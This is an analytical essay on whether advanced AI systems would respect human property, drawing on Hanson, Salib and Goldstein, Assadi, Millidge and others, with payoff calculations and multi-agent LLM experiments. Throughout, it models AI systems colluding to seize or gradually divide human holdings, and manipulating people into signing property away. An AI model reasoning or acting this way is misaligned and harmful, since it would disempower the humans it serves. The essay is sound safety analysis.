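The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument on his blog in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values*. He asked readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether the inhabitants obeyed the law and left pensioners' savings alone. He argued that humans will be in that position once robots can do everything better. If the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings. He returned to the subject in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested proving that AI systems would always keep benign values. Hanson thought it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties.

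Whether robots would respect human holdings depends on Hanson's condition that they and humans use the same law. He gives good reasons to want a shared law but says less about why robots would keep to it once they could maintain a separate one for themselves.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that under today's law, humans and AI systems with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that the two sides could trade. Many small trades over time, they argue, would make peace worth more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein don't regard this as a complete solution.

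Whether trade gives an AI system a reason to leave human holdings alone depends on how much the trade is worth, as some invented numbers show. Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 a year to the system, which values each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's. The stream of income is then worth 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If seizing everything humans own would bring in 10, the system does better to keep trading. But if human work becomes worth only 0.2 a year, the stream is worth 4, and the system gains more by seizing.

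Assadi's version is meant to hold even if humans end up doing no useful work and living entirely off their investments. He argues that AI systems would still leave human property alone, because each would fear being next, and because other systems would stop working and investing if property became unsafe. He calls secure property a Schelling focal point.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose property he values at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and share the proceeds. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that everyone else's property would then look unsafe. He also describes Soviet Russia's attempt to abolish private property between 1918 and 1921. In the interview he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of the two largest cities by almost 60 per cent.

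Neither example tests the premise very well. Americans have several other reasons not to rob Alaska, including friends and relatives there. Russia was in a civil war, and the Bolsheviks attacked nearly all private property at once, so the collapse is poor evidence about a seizure limited to one easily recognised group. Algeria's government, for example, took the settlers' farms in 1963 but left the oil companies in place for years.

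### Could AI systems respect only one another's property?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI systems might need property rights but deny that humans would benefit. They argue that two AI systems could agree to leave each other's things alone without treating most of the Earth as belonging to humans, who could do little to defend it. They also think stealing from humans would not hurt a system's reputation among other AI systems, just as people do not consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen.

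In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak that they were "incapable of all resistance". He wrote that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them and they could not own anything against their masters' wishes. Hume, who supplied the rule of present possession, therefore thought it covered only those who could make others feel their resentment.

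*On Owning Galaxies* describes property rights as entries in government databases, always backed by force, and argues that there is no reason a pact among AI systems would include people who were not parties to it. *Dos Capital* quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to waving a crayon-written ownership claim at the ocean.

Assadi's best answer is that the line between humans and AI systems may move. Suppose some AI systems are weaker than others. The weaker ones still do useful work today, but newer systems will one day replace them, and they will then live off their savings, as the humans already do. If AI systems establish that owners who no longer work can lose everything, the weaker ones will have accepted a rule that could later be used to take their own holdings.

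Filan objected that AI systems might take only from owners who produce nothing, since the boundary between them and productive owners is obvious. Some systems might also never become obsolete, because engineers could design them to be easily upgraded, as the human brain is not. The strongest systems, doing perhaps 60 per cent of the work, would then have no reason to fear losing their own holdings. Assadi replied that they would still need the systems doing the other 40 per cent, which might strike or even wreck their own data centres if they expected to be next. Filan pointed out that the strong systems could run copies of themselves on any hardware they captured. Conquerors of land have never been able to do that, so AI systems may be more tempted by wars of conquest than states were.

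The argument is therefore strongest if AI systems keep improving for a long time and no system feels secure about its place. That is quite plausible, but humans would then be protected by other systems' fears for their own holdings. This protection fails if the weaker systems can convince themselves that humans were a special case, as people have usually found it easy to do about others.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI systems to have ways of trusting one another that humans lack, such as inspecting each other's minds. A system that had robbed humans could then prove that it had no plans to rob anyone else, so the robbery would set no precedent. Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so a system might struggle to prove this. He also points out that very unequal organisations coexist now. Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on the beach,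 yet it leaves his stall alone. But both are subject to a government that is stronger than either and answers partly to voters, including the seller's customers. For the comparison to hold, Assadi also needs to show that AI systems would have a stronger authority over them that cares about humans.

Assadi argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Spain made the Aztec royal family nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands until after the British left. He concedes that settlers nearly wiped out the Tasmanians and took all their land. He attributes this to the huge technological gap and to the two sides never having shared a system of property. He therefore wants AI systems to join the human property system early, while they still need human partners.

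Even with AI property rights, he puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10 per cent, and perhaps twice that without them, though he makes fairly clear that these are guesses. He expects wars and some seizures to continue in either case, so he is not predicting that holdings will stay where they are.

### When dividing human holdings would pay

A calculation illustrates the third premise. Suppose five AI systems could divide human holdings worth 10, so that each gains 2. Doing so might set off a general contest over everyone's property, in which each system would lose 20. If the chance of a contest is *p*, each system expects to gain 2 − 20*p* from the division. Keeping the human allocation is therefore better for the systems only if *p* is above 10 per cent.

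| Who takes what | Gain to each taker | Cost to each of a contest | Freeze pays if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five systems divide 10 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Two systems divide 10 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| One system takes all 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Five systems divide 10, contest is mild | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Five systems divide 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 1% |

With more systems, each has less to gain from dividing human holdings, so the freeze is easier to sustain. It is also easier to sustain when humans own very little of the economy, because even a 1 per cent risk of general disorder is then enough to protect their share. The dangerous time would be when humans still own a great deal and AI systems have just become able to take it. Anything humans can still offer or destroy also lowers the risk needed to protect their holdings. If leaving humans in place is worth 1 to each system, the net gain from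 the division falls to 1, and a 5 per cent risk is enough.

A system that acts alone needs a much stronger deterrent because it keeps everything it takes, but its rivals get nothing and so have more reason to punish it. If all five systems share the proceeds, only the humans are left to object. A contest is therefore probably less likely in that case, where the argument holds only if the chance of a contest is above 10 per cent.

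Still, the five must agree how to divide the 10. They might take equal shares or shares in proportion to what each already owns, and the stronger systems will prefer whichever gives them more. This dispute seems to me a better reason to expect trouble than the fear of being next, because it arises even if every system is sure that only humans will lose. Keeping the existing allocation avoids the dispute, as keeping an old provincial boundary does between neighbouring states.

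The systems could also take a little at a time. If they took a tenth of human holdings, each would gain 0.2, and keeping the freeze would be better for them only if the seizure had more than a 1 per cent chance of starting a contest. Suppose the chance is 0.5 per cent, because a small seizure looks like a tax. Each system's expected gain would still be 0.1. After ten such seizures humans would have nothing left, and the total risk of a contest would have been only about 5 per cent.

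Assadi's own historical examples suggest that this worry is realistic. He considers Andrew Jackson's expulsion of the Cherokees irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States. He thinks Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy made economic sense, though he does not call it just. Jefferson wanted to turn Native Americans into modern farmers who would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to obtain the rest through half-forced sales. An AI system that copied this policy would leave human property rights in place but acquire about nine tenths of what humans own.

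Accidents are a further danger. Filan suggested that each AI system might have a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something from humans, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 systems acted independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that the systems would police one another.

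### Experiments with language models

Nobody can measure the chance of a contest among systems that do not exist yet, but researchers have studied how today's language models settle on common rules. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 AI agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. They received a reward if their picks matched and a penalty if they did not. Each agent was given a record of only its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group.

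The groups nevertheless converged on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them. The researchers then added agents that always chose a different name, and a large enough minority of them could switch the whole group to that name.

This result supports the claim that AI systems can reach a convention without anyone directing them, but it is much weaker evidence that they would reach the convention of keeping human holdings. The agents owned nothing, and one letter was as good as another, so no agent could gain by breaking the convention once the rest had adopted it. There was also no group too weak to punish the others, as humans would be. If anything, the committed minorities show how a few stubborn systems might replace a convention that rests only on what everyone expects.

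Two experiments from 2024 deal more directly with property. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues gave groups of agents a shared resource, such as a lake of fish, that recovered if they did not take too much. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai and colleagues let agents farm, trade or rob one another. The agents robbed one another at first, but became peaceful after accepting one agent as ruler. This result is closer to Thomas Hobbes than to Hume, because the peace came from a sovereign and not from respect for what each agent had at the start.

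The models in all three studies are old, and newer ones may behave differently. A more useful experiment would give agents unequal holdings, recorded in writing, include some owners who could not retaliate, and let the others vote to divide those owners' holdings. Researchers could then see whether the voters went on to divide anyone else's.

### Three roles humans might have

Writers on AI property have compared humans with pensioners, hens, mice and aristocrats, but apparently not with the parties to a boundary settlement. The comparison below is therefore new analysis. It matters because the three groups affected by a new frontier fared very differently.

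Humans might be *a state party to the bargain*, like Kenya or Algeria at Cairo. This fits a period in which people still run the armies, courts and chip factories, and can harm AI systems as much as AI systems can harm them. The best case for the comparison is that humans might keep their place even after they became weak. Lesotho could never have defended itself against South Africa, which surrounds it, but it was a recognised state, and it kept its borders. If humans joined a settlement early, AI systems might keep them in it long after becoming able to force them out, which is roughly what Assadi hopes for. But Lesotho was already weak in 1966, and other governments knew this when they admitted it. Humans would grow weak after joining, and AI systems might then want to renegotiate.

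Humans might be like the departing empire. Spain's provincial boundaries outlived Spanish rule by two centuries, although Spain had no power to enforce them. *On Owning Galaxies* claims that property always depends on the power of its owner or of some state, and the Spanish case is the best available answer to that claim. Boundaries can outlast the people who drew them if others find them useful, and AI systems might keep using human land registers, company law and contracts indefinitely for the same reason.

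Keeping the existing divisions of property would not do humans much good, however. The Spanish Crown lost everything inside its boundaries even though the boundaries themselves survived. AI systems could likewise keep every company and plot of land exactly as human law defined it and change only the owners. Individual Spaniards had better prospects than the Crown. Juan Percheman kept his 2,000 acres in Florida, but he had an American court willing to hear his claim.

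The remaining possibility is that humans are *inhabitants whom nobody asked*, like the people of the invented valley. AI systems would agree on which of them controlled each region or industry, and that system would also control the humans there. At best, this could be tolerable. Most people on the wrong side of an African border kept their homes and fields, because the new government gained nothing by evicting them. In the interview with Filan, Assadi repeats a story that the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the people instead. Unlike those farmers, humans who produced nothing to tax would depend on the system in charge being kind or not needing the space.

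An agreement among AI systems would also not protect these inhabitants from their own ruler, just as the Cairo pledge did not protect Uganda's Asians from Amin.

Of the three comparisons, the one with the inhabitants seems closest to the situation the argument is supposed to cover, in which humans can neither resist nor contribute. The comparison with a state party fits the years before humans lose those abilities. That change might go unnoticed, because no independence day would mark it.

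### Keeping the title and losing the rest

A person can lose property in ways that don't change the legal record. A freeze on holdings protects *formal title*, the right that a register or contract gives. It may not protect *real control*, which is the ability to decide what happens to the property, or the owner's *share*, which is the fraction of everything there is that he owns.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humans with Europe's landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within one or two centuries they had little economic or political power, and in many countries they lost it without violence. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and landowners could not easily buy shares in every promising firm. Millidge expects AI to create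 new forms of capital that human investors will understand even less than landowners understood industry.

Millidge adds that if even 1 per cent of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the present owners' share shrinks geometrically. At that rate it would take 69 rounds to halve. But he thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, which makes the decline much faster.

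Suppose, to be generous to Millidge, that the human share of the economy halves in each round while the economy quadruples. After five rounds the human share has fallen from 100 per cent to about 3 per cent, but the economy is 1,024 times as large, so humans are 32 times as rich as when they began. Millidge accepts that this could happen and that people might live in great comfort, but they would still have lost most of their say over the future.

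His model assumes that value leaks in only one direction. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy objected that if people could fully align their AI systems, those systems would work for the existing owners and little value would leak. Others disagreed about how well the heirs of the nobility had done. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel describe a future in which human owners keep their capital and let it compound, making extreme inequality among humans the main worry. *Dos Capital* replies that this assumes that humans stay in control and that AI systems don't become owners. It argues that if AI systems do become owners, they will be the best investors and will end up with nearly all the capital, even if nobody confiscates what humans own.

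Assadi expects AI systems to own most property whatever humans do, and is not much troubled by this. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one defender of the paper's idea compared humans with South Korea and AI systems with the United States. South Koreans are poorer than Americans but rich by historical standards. However, the comparison doesn't account for South Korea's army, ally and exports.

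Boundaries are a poor guide to this problem because the amount of land hardly changes, so a country that keeps its borders keeps its fraction of the Earth's surface. The economy can grow, so a family's fraction of it can fall towards zero even if the family keeps all its shares and no one breaks a rule.

Humans may lose control of what they own before they lose ownership. Millidge notes that investors already have limited power over managers, who know the business and work on it every day. With AI managers, the gap in knowledge would be much larger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) extends the point to whole societies. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those jobs, institutions would be under less pressure to serve people and could drift away from human interests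 without a coup or theft. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise argues that labour-replacing AI would reduce the incentive to care about humans while strengthening those who already hold power.

This is a serious difficulty for the idea of a freeze, because the value of a human owner's title depends on the state that enforces it. Kulveit and his co-authors do not need to deny the three premises, because AI systems could fully honour human title and humans could still lose control of the government that taxes their property.

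Frozen holdings can also change by consent. Two states may agree to move an inherited boundary, and an owner may sell. *On Owning Galaxies* warns that an advanced AI could get people to sign away their property in a legally binding way. A treaty that one state forced on another is invalid under modern law, but the law gives much less protection to a person who freely signed a bad contract with someone far cleverer.

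A commenter who appears to be the writer Scott Alexander, replying to *On Owning Galaxies*, defended the survival of property as one of many possible outcomes. The commenter argued that if companies succeed in making AI systems obey the law and serve their users, rich people and officials will be invested in the existing order, and nobody will have much time to change it. But humans would then keep their holdings because AI systems do what people built them to do. The AI systems would not need to fear one another, so the argument from settled lines would add little to the explanation.

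### What AI systems can own now

No country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a refusal to register copyright in a picture whose only listed author was a machine. One of its reasons was that copyright belongs to a work's author from the start, and a machine cannot own property.

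Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations are not human either, yet they can hold property, make contracts and sue. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI system could do the same through a company. Someone would set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that put the software in charge, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. No court seems to have tested the idea, and many company laws dissolve a company that has no members.

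AI systems can already control things they do not own. A program that holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the funds in it, whoever legally owns them. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, dealt with suppliers and set the prices, some of them below cost, but other people owned the money and the goods.

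Assadi does not think today's AI systems should have property rights. He would wait for systems whose goals stay much the same across settings, then let them earn wages and own land, shares and bonds. Humans would also have to keep their promises to these systems, but *Beyond Control*, a summary of Salib and Goldstein's proposal, raises the possibility that humans under pressure would break a burdensome promise and attack first.
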